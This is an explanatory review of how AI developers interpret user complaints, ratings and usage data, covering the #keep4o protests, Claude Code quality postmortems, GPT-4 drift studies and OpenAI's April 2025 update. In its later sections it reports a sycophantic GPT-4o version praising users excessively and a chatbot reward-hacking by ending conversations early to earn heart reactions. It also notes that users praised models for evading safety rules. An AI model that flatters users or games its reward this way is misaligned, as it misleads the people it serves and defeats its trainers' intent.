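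In *The GPT-4o Shock*, Naito (2025) compared 74 Japanese and 76 English posts from 8 and 9 August, nearly all of them from X. Naito searched for terms such as "4o" instead of a campaign hashtag. Attachment appeared in 78% of the Japanese posts and 38% of the English ones. English speakers wrote more insults, jokes and criticism of OpenAI.

Naito attributes the gap to culture, drawing on a theory that people in East Asia tend to define themselves more through relationships than people in the West do. The posts aren't enough to test that theory. People who post about AI on X in Japan may differ from their English-speaking counterparts in age, in how they use ChatGPT, or in how freely they show emotion online. Some of the gap may also come from the coding rules, which put posts with an ambiguous emotional tone in the more emotional category, since Naito found that such posts were more common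 in Japanese.

The reported reliability also doesn't match the number of disagreements. Naito coded the posts with GPT-5's help and reports a kappa of 0.82 but also 27 disagreements between the two sets of codes for the 150 posts. That is a raw agreement of 82%, and kappa should be lower than raw agreement whenever some agreement would occur by chance. With the study's mix of categories, kappa would be about 0.70.

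Even so, coding errors probably don't explain the whole gap. If all 27 disputed posts were Japanese and Naito had wrongly counted every one as attachment, the Japanese share would still be 42%. In fact, many of the disputes were about sarcasm and memes, which were more common in English. A company that read only the English posts would probably have underestimated how personal the loss felt to protesters in Japan.

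### Why the shares can't be taken literally

The three studies give very different answers to what sounds like one question.

| Study | Posts | How the researcher found them | Share showing attachment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naito, Japanese | 74 | Keywords, 8–9 August 2025 | 78% |
| Naito, English | 76 | Keywords, 8–9 August 2025 | 38% |
| Lai, English | 1,482 | #keep4o, 6–14 August 2025 | 27% |
| Wu, many languages | 57,419 | #keep4o, August 2025 to March 2026 | 15% |

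Naito put each post in a single category and leaned toward emotion in doubtful cases. Lai's coders could give a post any number of codes, and gave 59% of posts none. Wu counted attachment only when a post used it as a reason for keeping GPT-4o, which was 15% of all posts, or 37% of those that gave a reason. These figures can all be correct, but none of them is the share of GPT-4o's users who were attached to it.

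Two of the studies also searched for a campaign's slogan, an extreme case of selection bias because the search term selects people by their opinion. Even people who disliked GPT-5 may have complained without using the slogan if they didn't care about GPT-4o.

The percentages also count posts rather than people. The ten most active accounts in Lai's collection wrote 416 of the 1,482 posts, which is more than the 402 that showed relational attachment. The published percentages are therefore consistent with ten people having written all 402, though that almost certainly didn't happen. A simple improvement would be to report the share of accounts that made each complaint at least once.

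Another difficulty is that the posts had an audience. Almost half of the 598 replies in the same collection were to Altman or OpenAI, so their writers were lobbying the people who could reverse the decision. One farewell to GPT-4o read, "Rest in latent space, my love." Its writer may have been heartbroken, exaggerating for effect, or both. Lai acknowledges that people may amplify grief and outrage in public.

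Embarrassment could have the opposite effect. In Wu's data, 13% of the posts that made a demand objected to how others portrayed GPT-4o's users, for instance as addicted or delusional. People who expect such ridicule may complain that their workflow was disrupted without mentioning that they miss the model as a friend.

The collections are much better at showing the range of grievances, and small samples can be enough. Naito found no new kinds of attachment after about 120 posts. Wu's much larger collection added complaints that hardly anyone could have made in the first week, such as those about rerouting.

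### Reactions outside the campaign

Rahimzadeh and colleagues' Reddit study is a partial check because it didn't depend on a slogan. The full collection has 668,063 posts from October 2022 to December 2025. If a post mentioned only one AI model, a language model labeled it positive, neutral or negative, and these labels matched human coders' labels fairly well. The researchers then compared equal periods before and after each release.

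After GPT-5's release, the share of negative posts rose by 10.3 percentage points and the share of positive posts fell by 3.5 points, so the anger extended beyond people using #keep4o. Complaints about removed features, forced upgrades and declining performance all became more common. Many of these complaints faded after OpenAI released GPT-5.1, although the researchers saw more relief from the earlier dispute than enthusiasm for the new model.

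The comparison with earlier posts is essential because posts on these forums are usually more negative than positive. Over the whole period, 38% were negative and only 20% were positive. Without the comparison, a company might mistake the usual complaints for a reaction to its latest model.

The study also shows that a new model need not cause a backlash. The share of negative posts fell by 10.5 points after Anthropic released Claude 4, which would be hard to explain if people simply hated change. But Claude 4 came out at the same time as the general release of Claude Code, a popular programming tool, so some of the praise was for the tool.

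The sharpest rise in negative posts, 16 points, followed the release of R1 by the Chinese company DeepSeek. Much of the anger came from people who couldn't use the model because of errors and downtime. Posts about it rose from 119 to 2,253, so most of the people posting after the release probably had not posted before it. A before-and-after comparison therefore can't show how much of the rise in negative posts came from people changing their minds and how much came from new people posting.

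### Complaints inside conversations

Users also complain directly to the chatbot. Someone who asks for a yes or no and gets a full sentence may type, "I said YES or NO only." Because this takes seconds and is not public, these complaints should come from many people who would never join a campaign, though not from those who close the window in disgust without complaining. The company can also see exactly which answer caused the annoyance.

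Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labeled every user message after the first in 109 conversations from two public collections. They counted praise and four kinds of negative feedback: rephrasing a request, pointing out an error, pointing out an error and saying how to fix it, and asking for missing information. Later in the conversations, more than half of users' messages contained feedback, and most of it was negative.

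That doesn't mean most users were unhappy. Under this scheme, a user who asks the chatbot to label a chart axis has given negative feedback, even if they are satisfied. Also, about two-thirds of the conversations came from an earlier dataset in which researchers had already marked feedback, so the sample probably contains more feedback than usual.

A more direct approach is to ask users which answers disappointed them. In *Beyond Fluent Responses*, Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026) used 107 English conversations with ChatGPT in which users had identified those answers. Of the 824 user messages, 147 (17.8%) came straight after a disappointing answer.

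The researchers then tested whether software could identify those 147 messages. Their measure was roughly the share of flagged messages that followed a disappointing answer, averaged over strict and loose settings. Random flagging would score 17.8%. GPT-5.1, given only the user's message, scored 26%, and the best methods scored about 33%. Much of the dissatisfaction barely showed in what people typed. One disappointed user, for example, wrote only "SHORTER."

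The signs of dissatisfaction may also vary by language. Some dissatisfied English speakers repeated a request, but in one Japanese conversation a user did much the same without being dissatisfied. The Japanese sample had only 192 messages, so this is a reason for caution rather than a finding about Japanese users. A company that used one detector worldwide could mistake a difference in manners for a difference in satisfaction.

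Praise can also mislead. Liu and colleagues found that users tended to praise a model for going along with inappropriate requests. In one of their two collections, many of the prompts that led to praise were attempts to get around the model's safety rules, and users praised the model to encourage it. Training on such praise would reward the behavior the developer was trying to prevent.

### Whether training on corrections helps

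A correction may improve the answer it refers to without teaching the model anything useful for other conversations. To test whether corrections have this wider benefit, Liu and colleagues had a stronger model, GPT-4o mini, rewrite answers that had drawn negative feedback, using that feedback. For comparison, GPT-4o mini also answered the same requests from scratch, without seeing the feedback. The researchers then trained two small models on each set of answers.

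On MT-Bench, a test with 80 short two-part questions, training on the feedback-based answers gave better results than training on the fresh answers in three of four comparisons and about the same result in the fourth. On WildBench, which has longer and more detailed requests, it gave worse results in all four. In the worst case, the score was 31.8, compared with 51.7 for the fresh answers. The researchers suggest that learning to guess at unspoken wishes may make a model less careful about following explicit instructions.

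In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) dispute the view that feedback is too noisy to use. They asked models to revise answers from real conversations, with and without the user's feedback. A large model fixed the problem in 89% of cases with feedback and 70% without it. A small model fixed it in 53% of cases with feedback and 26% without.

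Don-Yehiya and colleagues also argue that the usual way of comparing two answers, asking a language model to judge which is better, is biased. They looked at cases in which only the revision made with feedback had fixed the problem. For the large model's revisions, the judge preferred the corrected answer 34% of the time. It often missed the problem that the user had pointed out.

This is a good reason to distrust automatic judges, but the 89% also came from one. A language model decided whether each revision had dealt with the feedback, and a model that has seen the feedback when writing its revision has an obvious advantage on that test. For real conversations, the judge agreed only weakly with human annotators (kappa 0.24). It agreed with them much more (0.81) in a second experiment, where the researchers planted errors in good answers. In that experiment, feedback raised the large model's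 success rate from 86% to 96% and the small model's from 43% to 78%. So feedback can clearly help a model repair an answer, but the size of the benefit in real conversations is uncertain.

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, trained models on users' follow-up messages without first sorting them into praise and complaints. Their method goes back to the model's original answer and calculates how likely each word, or part of a word, would have been if the model had already seen the user's next message. The training signal for each piece is:

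log(probability with the follow-up / probability without it)

Suppose the model gave the words after "YES" a probability of 0.6, but would have given them 0.06 if it had known that the user would object. The signal is log(0.06/0.6), or about −2.3, so training makes those words less likely. Words that the follow-up makes more probable get a positive signal.

The researchers used 14,000 real conversations to train four small models. The largest gain was on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, where one model's score rose from 37.9 to 46.1. Most other gains were under three points, and the same model's score on difficult technical questions fell from 9.0 to 7.8. Ordinary follow-up messages are therefore useful for training, though usually only a little.

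Many corrections should not change a model's general behavior. Someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan wants something that most other people asking for pasta recipes don't. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a language model to sort the negative feedback in real conversations, and it classified only 47.9% as feedback that should apply to everyone who asked the same question. The rest might help a chatbot adapt to the person who gave it.

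These training experiments also did not test whether the models became more flattering. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, under idealized assumptions, their method trains a model toward whatever the user in the conversation would reward. They also report that irrelevant follow-ups do little harm. Mistaken complaints are a harder case because they are relevant to the answer. If a user insists that a correct answer is wrong, a model trained on that reply could learn to abandon correct answers when users object.

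## Checking whether the model changed as users say

Before a company trains on a complaint, it can check whether the model changed in the way the user describes. Many complaints combine a symptom, which the user noticed in the model's answers, with a guess about its cause. In the forum thread *Perceived Drop in GPT-5 Quality Over the Last Few Weeks*, one user felt that GPT-5 was reasoning less well and suspected that OpenAI had cut its thinking time to save server capacity. The user had only the model's answers to go on and admitted that this explanation might be speculation.

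Users can correctly notice a change in a model's behavior but misidentify its cause. In spring 2026, benvanik posted *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, an analysis of 6,852 sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* credits the work to Stella Laurenzo, who found that Claude had begun editing code before studying it properly. She attributed this to an update that hid the model's reasoning from users. Boris Cherny, who works on Claude Code, replied that the update changed only the display, not the model's reasoning. But Anthropic investigated and found three other changes that fitted many of the symptoms. If the company had stopped after ruling out that update, it would have dismissed a largely correct complaint.

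### Three changes to Claude Code

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a postmortem of 23 April 2026, traced the complaints to changes in the software and instructions around the models. Developers who used the same models directly through Anthropic's API were unaffected.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium because users had complained about long waits. At high effort, the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort produced slightly less intelligent work with much shorter waits on most tasks. Users soon reported that Claude Code seemed less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.

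Anthropic had first tried to make the effort setting easier to find, but most users stayed on medium. They may have been happy with it, but people often leave defaults alone, and someone who didn't connect bad code with the effort setting had no reason to change it. Anthropic sided with the users who had written in to say they would rather have high effort by default and lower it for simple tasks. It did not report how many there were.

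The second change, on 26 March, contained a bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning so that the model can refer back to why it made an edit. Anthropic wanted to delete old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, to make resuming faster and cheaper. Instead, the software deleted it again at every later turn. As Claude worked, it had less and less record of its reasons, and users noticed forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools. Anthropic believes the bug also caused separate complaints that usage limits were running out too fast, because the deletions made the system reprocess text it could otherwise have reused. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

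On 16 April, Anthropic released Opus 4.7, which tended to be wordy. To shorten its output, the company added a system prompt instruction to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and no more than 100 in a final answer, unless the task required more detail. Several weeks of testing had shown no harm from the instruction. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines of the prompt to see what each one did and ran broader tests. One of these showed a 3% drop in performance, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

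| Change | In effect (2026) | Who could be affected | Main symptom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default effort | 4 March to 7 April | Users who kept the default | Less intelligent work |
| Repeated deletion of reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Users who resumed a session after more than an hour | Forgetfulness, repetition, limits used up quickly |
| Instruction to be brief | 16 to 20 April | Users of three recent models, whatever their habits | Worse code |

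Together, these changes looked like a vague general decline. Three programmers using Claude on 30 March could have had different experiences. The first has set the effort to high and finishes every session in one sitting, so nothing seems wrong. The second uses the default and finds Claude less clever than it was in February. The third also uses the default but returns to the same session each morning, and finds Claude forgetful as well as less clever. By 13 April, Anthropic has undone the changes that affected the other two, but on 17 April the first programmer starts getting worse code too. The three would disagree in their posts about what was wrong, when it began and whether anything had happened.

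Anthropic began investigating the reports in early March but at first couldn't distinguish them from normal variation in user feedback. Its staff often used a different build of Claude Code from the public one. Two unrelated internal experiments also made the deletion bug hard to reproduce, and the bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle. Anthropic took more than a week to confirm the cause after users began complaining about the bug.

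Anthropic has since promised to have more employees use the exact public version and to run a broad set of tests on every change to Claude Code's system prompt. It will gradually introduce changes that might reduce intelligence, with a longer trial period. It credited the users who had sent feedback through the tool or posted specific, reproducible examples.

### What the explanation left open

Some complaints don't fit these dates. Laurenzo's analysis dates the start of the decline to February, before the first of the three changes. The evidence for a February start is weak because Laurenzo had lost most of the detailed records from January, the month used as the baseline for good performance. InfoQ also reports complaints that Claude Code was handing tasks to Haiku, a cheaper model, more often than users expected. The postmortem did not address these complaints.

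The size of the decline is also uncertain. In *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*, Nolan (2026) reports that the head of one security company said his team had measured a 47% drop in code quality. Anthropic's 3% figure came from one test of one change, so the two aren't comparable. Nolan also cites tests in which Opus 4.7 introduced security flaws in 52% of tasks, compared with 51% for the older Opus 4.1. A one-point gap between two models is hardly evidence that Claude Code suddenly declined.

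Many users suspected that Anthropic had lowered quality because it was short of computing power. Anthropic told Nolan that demand had stretched its infrastructure, but attributed the problems to the specific technical causes it had documented. These explanations can overlap, since less reasoning reduces both waiting time and computing costs. The company's motive matters for trust, but users could be right that answers got worse whatever the motive was. Some users felt "gaslit" because Anthropic's early replies had implied that nothing was wrong.

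### The faults of August 2025

Anthropic had a similar problem seven months earlier, when, as its *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes, three overlapping bugs affected the systems that run its models. On 5 August, the first bug began sending 0.8% of requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. A routine change on 29 August to how Anthropic spread work among its servers increased the number of misdirected requests, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, the bug affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some people got a long run of poor answers while others got none.

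The second bug occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third could remove the most likely next word from the model's options. It appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated details, such as whether engineers had debugging tools switched on, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

Anthropic's standard tests missed all this, partly because Claude often recovered from a single mistake. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's routine server change.

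User reports helped show which models a bug had affected. On 9 September, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a public incident log, listed two bugs as resolved. Three days later, the company added that one of them had also affected the older model Opus 3, having noticed that users' complaints about Opus 3 matched the bug's symptoms.

Nobody intended the 2025 changes in Claude's behavior, so repairing the systems was enough. The 2026 changes began as deliberate decisions about speed, cost and length. Anthropic could fix the deletion bug without asking what users preferred, but setting the default effort meant choosing between faster answers and better ones. In both years, users' complaints had a real basis even though the models themselves were not at fault, as Willison noted of the 2026 complaints.

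### Was GPT-4 getting worse?

An earlier dispute was about what it means for a model to get worse. By mid-2023, many enthusiasts were convinced that GPT-4 had got worse. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared its March and June versions, both of which OpenAI still offered to developers. In the study's first release, the researchers asked both versions whether each of 500 numbers was prime. Accuracy fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June, as Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported, and some users took this as proof that they had been right.

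All 500 numbers were prime, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) tested 500 composite (non-prime) numbers. The March version nearly always called these prime too, and the June version nearly always called them composite. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that neither version could do the task and that only their default guess had changed.

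Chen and colleagues later added 500 composite numbers of their own. GPT-4's accuracy on the full set fell from 84% in March to 51% in June. A model that always answered "composite" would score about the same as the June version, but the March version scored too high to have always answered "prime." If the March version still identified 97.6% of the primes, it must also have identified roughly 70% of the composites.

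The choice of numbers may explain the disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor excluded composites with any factor below 30, while Chen and colleagues picked theirs at random, and most random composites are divisible by 2, 3 or another small number. The March version may have correctly identified composites with small factors and guessed at the rest. In June, GPT-4 usually did not follow the instruction to work step by step, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4.

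Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's capability, what it can do, from its behavior, what it does in response to a particular prompt. In the study's programming test, for example, the share of GPT-4's programs that ran exactly as written fell from 52% to 10%, mostly because the June version put formatting marks around its code. When the researchers removed the extra text, 70% of the June version's programs passed the tests, up from 52% for the earlier version. GPT-4 had become better at programming, but worse for any company whose software ran its answers automatically.

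A tiny change in behavior can greatly change a score. When Chen and colleagues asked for a yes or no in a set format, GPT-4 complied 99.5% of the time in March and 0.5% in June, because the newer version capitalized the first letter.

This distinction affects the remedy. If the model has lost a capability, better prompts won't bring it back, and the company may need to restore the old model or train the new one further. If only the behavior has changed, a new instruction may be enough. But Narayanan and Kapoor accept that users can suffer just as much in either case, because a carefully built workflow may suddenly fail. Telling a user in the second case that the model is as capable as ever doesn't address the complaint.

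### Did the newer models lose empathy?

Some of the #keep4o protesters said that GPT-4o's successors lacked empathy. *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, by Michael and Anastasia Keeman, tested this claim. A clinical psychologist wrote the user's side of 14 emotional conversations about subjects such as grief, panic attacks and falling in love with a chatbot. Each conversation had ten user messages, which stayed the same whatever the model replied. Three OpenAI models went through every conversation five times, producing 2,100 responses. A language model then scored each response from 1 to 10 on six qualities.

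| Quality | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Crisis detection | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Advice safety | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The differences in empathy were small enough to be due to chance, but the other two were statistically significant. GPT-5-mini was better at recognizing that someone was in danger, and more willing to give advice that the scoring rules reserved for professionals. The result that the Keemans consider most serious came from a conversation with a 17-year-old who had a history of self-harm. GPT-4o averaged 3.6 for crisis detection on the second and third messages, while GPT-5-mini never fell below 7.8, though each model had only five attempts.

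The Keemans conclude that users who missed GPT-4o's empathy had misnamed the change and were reacting to a shift in how the models handled danger and advice. They had expected GPT-4o to score higher on empathy, so they weren't simply confirming their own view.

If we treat the 70 conversations per model as independent, a rough calculation from the published averages and spreads puts GPT-5-mini's average empathy score between 0.13 points below GPT-4o's and 0.33 points above it. The study is therefore unlikely to have missed a loss of even half a point on its own empathy scale.

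But the scale may not capture what users missed about GPT-4o. All three models had a median empathy score of 9 out of 10, which leaves little room to distinguish a good reply from an exceptional one. The instructions also told every model to be warm. If GPT-4o was warm by default and its successors were not, that instruction could have removed the difference users noticed.

The choice of judge adds to the doubt, because the scoring platform belongs to Michael Keeman's company and no human raters checked the scores. Kaplan (2026) points out in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* that an AI judge's biases should cancel when it scores a model before and after a change, unless the change falls entirely within the judge's blind spots. For example, a judge that treats formulaic sympathy as empathy might give full marks to replies that users found hollow.

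The test also used different products from the ones people were arguing about. The Keemans used the API, so they did not test ChatGPT with its own instructions. They tested GPT-5-mini, which is smaller than the full GPT-5 that many protesters were comparing with GPT-4o. Their version of GPT-4o dated from August 2024, before OpenAI released and then reversed its April 2025 update. The third model, o4-mini, was in the study only because of a configuration error.

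In addition, every conversation began with no shared history between the user and the model. Someone who had talked to GPT-4o for a year might have missed the context it had about their family and their jokes, which ten scripted messages can't reproduce. Some #keep4o protesters gave this kind of shared history as a reason for keeping the model.

The Keemans' explanation for the users' mistake is the least certain part of their paper. They suggest that GPT-4o was less consistent, and that people remembered its occasional brilliant replies. But o4-mini's empathy scores varied even more, and there was no comparable campaign to save it. The Keemans answer that few people used o4-mini for conversation, which is reasonable. However, no users took part in the study, so it couldn't test whether people were reacting to memorable replies, the handling of danger or something else. It also couldn't test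 whether people prefer GPT-4o's replies when they don't know which model wrote them, which would require blind comparisons.

The study doesn't show that the people who found the newer models cold were wrong, but it gives OpenAI a good reason not to restore all of the old model's behavior, since that might also bring back its failures to notice a crisis.

### How to check a complaint

The most direct check is to replay saved prompts on the old and new versions. The company needs the whole conversation, because a fault like Claude Code's deleted reasoning won't appear in response to a single question. It also needs the same system prompt, settings and public software that the user had. The model's name is not enough to identify a version. Kaplan cites a study in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful and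 helpful behavior in long conversations had reversed.

A model can answer the same question differently each time, so the company should also run the old version twice to measure this ordinary variation. When Chen and colleagues gave an opinion survey to GPT-3.5 twice, 2.8% of the March version's answers differed, as did 7.0% of the June version's. Between the March and June versions, 27% of the answers differed, far more than ordinary variation could explain.

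Kaplan also recommends checking the test itself by deliberately changing a model by a known amount and seeing whether the scores shift. For Claude Code, engineers could lower the reasoning effort. If the scores hardly moved, the same test could not rule out that the company had made the model less intelligent. In Kaplan's experiments, most of the random error came from the model's own variability, so adding questions improved precision more than a better judge would have.

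Next, the company can compare the dates of complaints with a log of everything it changed, including routine server work and app releases. It should sort complaints by symptom and use the date each user first noticed the problem, which may be weeks before they posted about it. In April 2026, a graph of all complaints about Claude Code would have mixed three problems together, but graphing only the complaints about forgetfulness might have shown that this problem began around 26 March.

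A match in timing can still mislead, because large AI companies change their products so often that some change will precede almost any rise in complaints. For example, Laurenzo's analysis linked the decline to the update that hid Claude's reasoning, but Cherny said the update did not affect the reasoning itself.

The company can test a suspected cause by comparing users who were exposed to it with users who weren't. Suppose it suspects the deletion bug, and the share of users reporting poor answers rises from 6% to 11% among those who resumed idle sessions, but only from 5% to 6% among those who never did. The bug may then account for four of the five points in the first group's increase. The one-point rise in both groups could come from another change, or from news stories that made people look for faults.

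This calculation assumes that the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, which may be false. People who return to a session the next day probably have larger projects, so the lower reasoning effort in March may also have hurt them more. The company could reduce this problem by looking only at users who had set the effort to high themselves.

### What it means to find no change

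When a check finds no difference, the company should report how large a difference it could have missed. The first bug of August 2025 initially sent 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong server. If engineers had sent 100 separate requests at random through the live system, the chance that none reached a wrong server would have been 0.992¹⁰⁰, or about 45%. With 500 requests, it would have been about 2%. If they had instead replayed the prompts on a correctly configured server, they would not have found the fault however many requests they sent.

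A null result also applies only to the settings tested. Kaplan trained a small reasoning model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, its behavior looked the same as if it had been trained only on correct advice, even when three-quarters of the training advice was harmful. With reasoning switched off, its behavior got steadily worse as the harmful share grew. Averaging over many qualities can also hide a change. In Kaplan's preliminary run, the overall score across seven qualities did not move, although two of them shifted clearly.

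If careful tests find no change, a large, widespread one is unlikely, and the company can consider other explanations. The user may have moved on to harder tasks, or may have begun to notice limits that were always there. Narayanan and Kapoor note that some skeptics suggested the second explanation in 2023.

Such an investigation can miss a fault, as OpenAI's did with its programming tool, Codex. After users complained that Codex was getting worse, *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reported in October 2025 that the team had found several small problems and some shifts in behavior, but no single large problem. According to *Ghost in the Codex Machine* (Fitch), the public version had contained another bug since 1 October. The bug gave programs launched by Codex different settings from those on the user's command line, and the programs silently fell back on alternatives, which could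 make Codex feel slow. Fitch, an outside user, reported the cause on 8 January 2026, with instructions for reproducing it. Replaying prompts on a development version would never have exposed the bug, because it appeared only in released versions and only on computers set up in certain ways.

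## Ratings, usage figures and A/B tests

Replaying prompts can show how a model's answers have changed, but not whether the change left users better or worse off. Companies look at ratings and usage figures to judge that. Usage figures have a big advantage over complaints because they include people who never post anything.

### What each signal records

| Signal | What the company records | How it can mislead |
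|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | A click on one answer, from a user who chose to rate it | Someone rewards a confident answer that is wrong |
| Choice between two answers | Which of two answers to the same prompt the user picked | The user skims both and picks the longer one |
| Frequency of use | Messages, conversations or days of use | A user sends ten messages because the first nine answers were no good |
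| Retention | Whether the user comes back within, say, a week | A user returns because their old notes are all there |
| Cancellation | The end of a paid subscription | A student cancels in June because the course is over |

Users give thumbs ratings and make side-by-side choices just after reading an answer. Someone who asks whether to quit their job may find out months later that the advice was bad, but is unlikely to go back and change the rating. Retention and cancellation figures leave more time for the consequences to show, but they reflect everything about the product at once, including its price and its competitors, so they are hard to trace to a single trait such as warmth.

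OpenAI was fairly late to adopt usage figures. In early 2023, it hired an audience measurement company to track how often people used ChatGPT, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Nick Turley, now the head of ChatGPT, told them that this was controversial at the time because some colleagues didn't see why it mattered whether people used the product. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important measure.

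### What randomization adds

An A/B test gives two versions of a product to two randomly chosen groups over the same period and compares the results. Suppose a company moves 100,000 users to a new model and leaves another 100,000 on the old one. Within a week, 60.5% of the people with the new model come back, compared with 60.0% of the others. The margin of error on the difference is about 0.4 points, so the new model probably brought a few more people back.

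Randomization removes the selection bias that makes complaints hard to interpret. Users are assigned to the old or new model at random, so both groups should contain about the same share of heavy users, people devoted to the old model and people who would never post. A news story or a school holiday affects both groups. The company can also count users who leave without complaining, because it knows which model they had.

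Ratings bring back some of the bias that random assignment removes, because users still decide whether to rate the version they get. Suppose there are 10,000 people in each group and nobody clicks more than once. The old model gets 200 thumbs-up and 100 thumbs-down, and the new one gets 300 and 100, so the share of positive ratings rises from 67% to 75%. More people may like the new model, or it may be chattier and have prompted clicks from some users who were already content. The other 9,600 people in its group didn't rate it.

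An A/B test doesn't remove the effect of people disliking change either, because only the group given the new version has to adjust. A company can avoid this problem by also running the test on people who have just signed up.

According to OpenAI's account of its 2025 procedure, a new model went through fixed sets of test questions, safety checks and hands-on testing by staff before an A/B test. In the A/B test, OpenAI gave the model to a small number of users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side choices and patterns of use.

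### The April 2025 update

For the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, OpenAI's engineers made many candidate versions with slightly different training recipes. They ran A/B tests with users on the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety. The version that stood out was called HH internally. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back to it daily.

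HH also had to pass what the company calls a "vibe check" by Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. The team thought HH felt off because it pushed too hard to keep the conversation going and its praise was excessive.

Accounts differ on how clear this warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, although some testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the Model Behavior team had created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. If so, some staff had already identified the problem, even if their discussion never reached the formal review. None of OpenAI's pre-launch tests tracked sycophancy, though Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022.

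OpenAI therefore had to weigh good numbers against a feeling, and it went with the numbers. It began releasing HH on Thursday, 24 April, and finished the next day. Vocal users immediately complained that ChatGPT was telling them they were geniuses. When one of them mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe," the chatbot replied that the idea "has potential." By Sunday, OpenAI had decided to go back to GG, the version it had released in late March.

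OpenAI said its new thumbs signal, combined with other changes such as improved memory and fresher data, had weakened the main check on flattery. Each change had looked beneficial when engineers tested it separately. OpenAI still considers the thumbs signal useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but it found that user feedback can favor agreeable answers.

The earlier example of a blunt answer and a flattering one shows how this can happen. With 80% of the weight on accuracy, the blunt answer scored 0.14 higher. Suppose three changes each take seven percentage points off that weight. After any one of them, the blunt answer still leads by about 0.08, so testing each change separately would reveal no problem. Together they reduce the weight to 59%, and the flattering answer leads by about 0.03.

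In this case, complaints and expert judgment revealed a problem that the A/B test had missed. The test may still have accurately measured whether users preferred HH's answers and came back. A person who hears that their business plan is brilliant has no easy way to tell that the chatbot would have said so about any plan. Once people posted their conversations, everyone could see that it also praised soggy cereal. A handful of clear examples was enough to establish the fault, regardless of how many users objected, because OpenAI's written principles, as the magazine Fortune pointed out, already stated that the assistant "exists to help the user, not flatter them."

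Complaints are not a reliable sign of flattery. GG was flattering too. Altman said at the time that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot sycophantic, and OpenAI went back to GG because it didn't want to lose that version's gains in math, science and coding. GG had been the default for about a month without provoking a comparable protest. Users seem to have reacted more to the sudden increase in flattery than to the amount of it.

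One of the first signs of trouble came from delighted customers. In March, Altman and other OpenAI leaders received a stream of puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. A search for complaints alone would have missed these emails, and such customers would have raised a satisfaction score.

The testers' success is also hard to generalize from. Neither account gives the number of times the Model Behavior team had similar doubts about a version that turned out fine. If such doubts are common, a company that always acted on them would block many good updates. OpenAI responded by giving such judgments more weight and letting behavior problems block a launch.

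### Training on what users choose

Users' preferences had shaped GPT-4o well before the thumbs signal. According to a Wall Street Journal article, as quoted by the blogger ziyunli, ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained GPT-4o on a distillation of their choices (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025, *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*). Staff called the approach LUPO, for "local user preference optimization."

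People involved in the training credited these choices with much of GPT-4o's popularity. But prerelease versions that relied heavily on them showed little improvement on internal tests of science or reasoning. Engineers kept using the signals in later updates, although some staff had warned that overusing them could make the model unsafe.

A common way to train on such choices is to give every answer a score, and to set the scores so that they predict what people will pick:

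probability of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If users pick the flattering answer over the candid one 60% of the time, the flattering answer's score is higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The gap is the same whether those users found the answer more useful or just enjoyed the compliment. Training favors the higher-scoring answer, so unless something offsets this, the model would come to flatter nearly everyone, including the 40% who preferred the candid answer.

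*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) is a rare public account of training on user feedback for a live product. The researchers trained a reward signal to predict when users would leave a "Love" reaction on a chatbot's message. They then gave randomly chosen users either a baseline model or one trained moderately or aggressively on this signal. Models trained more heavily on the signal received more Love reactions.

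When the researchers read the responses, the most visible change was a more positive, bubbly tone. They also found reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what its trainers intended. The aggressively trained model in particular had begun ending conversations unnecessarily, perhaps because people tend to react to goodbyes with a heart. The researchers could not have found this problem from the rate of Love reactions, which was highest for the model where the problem was worst.

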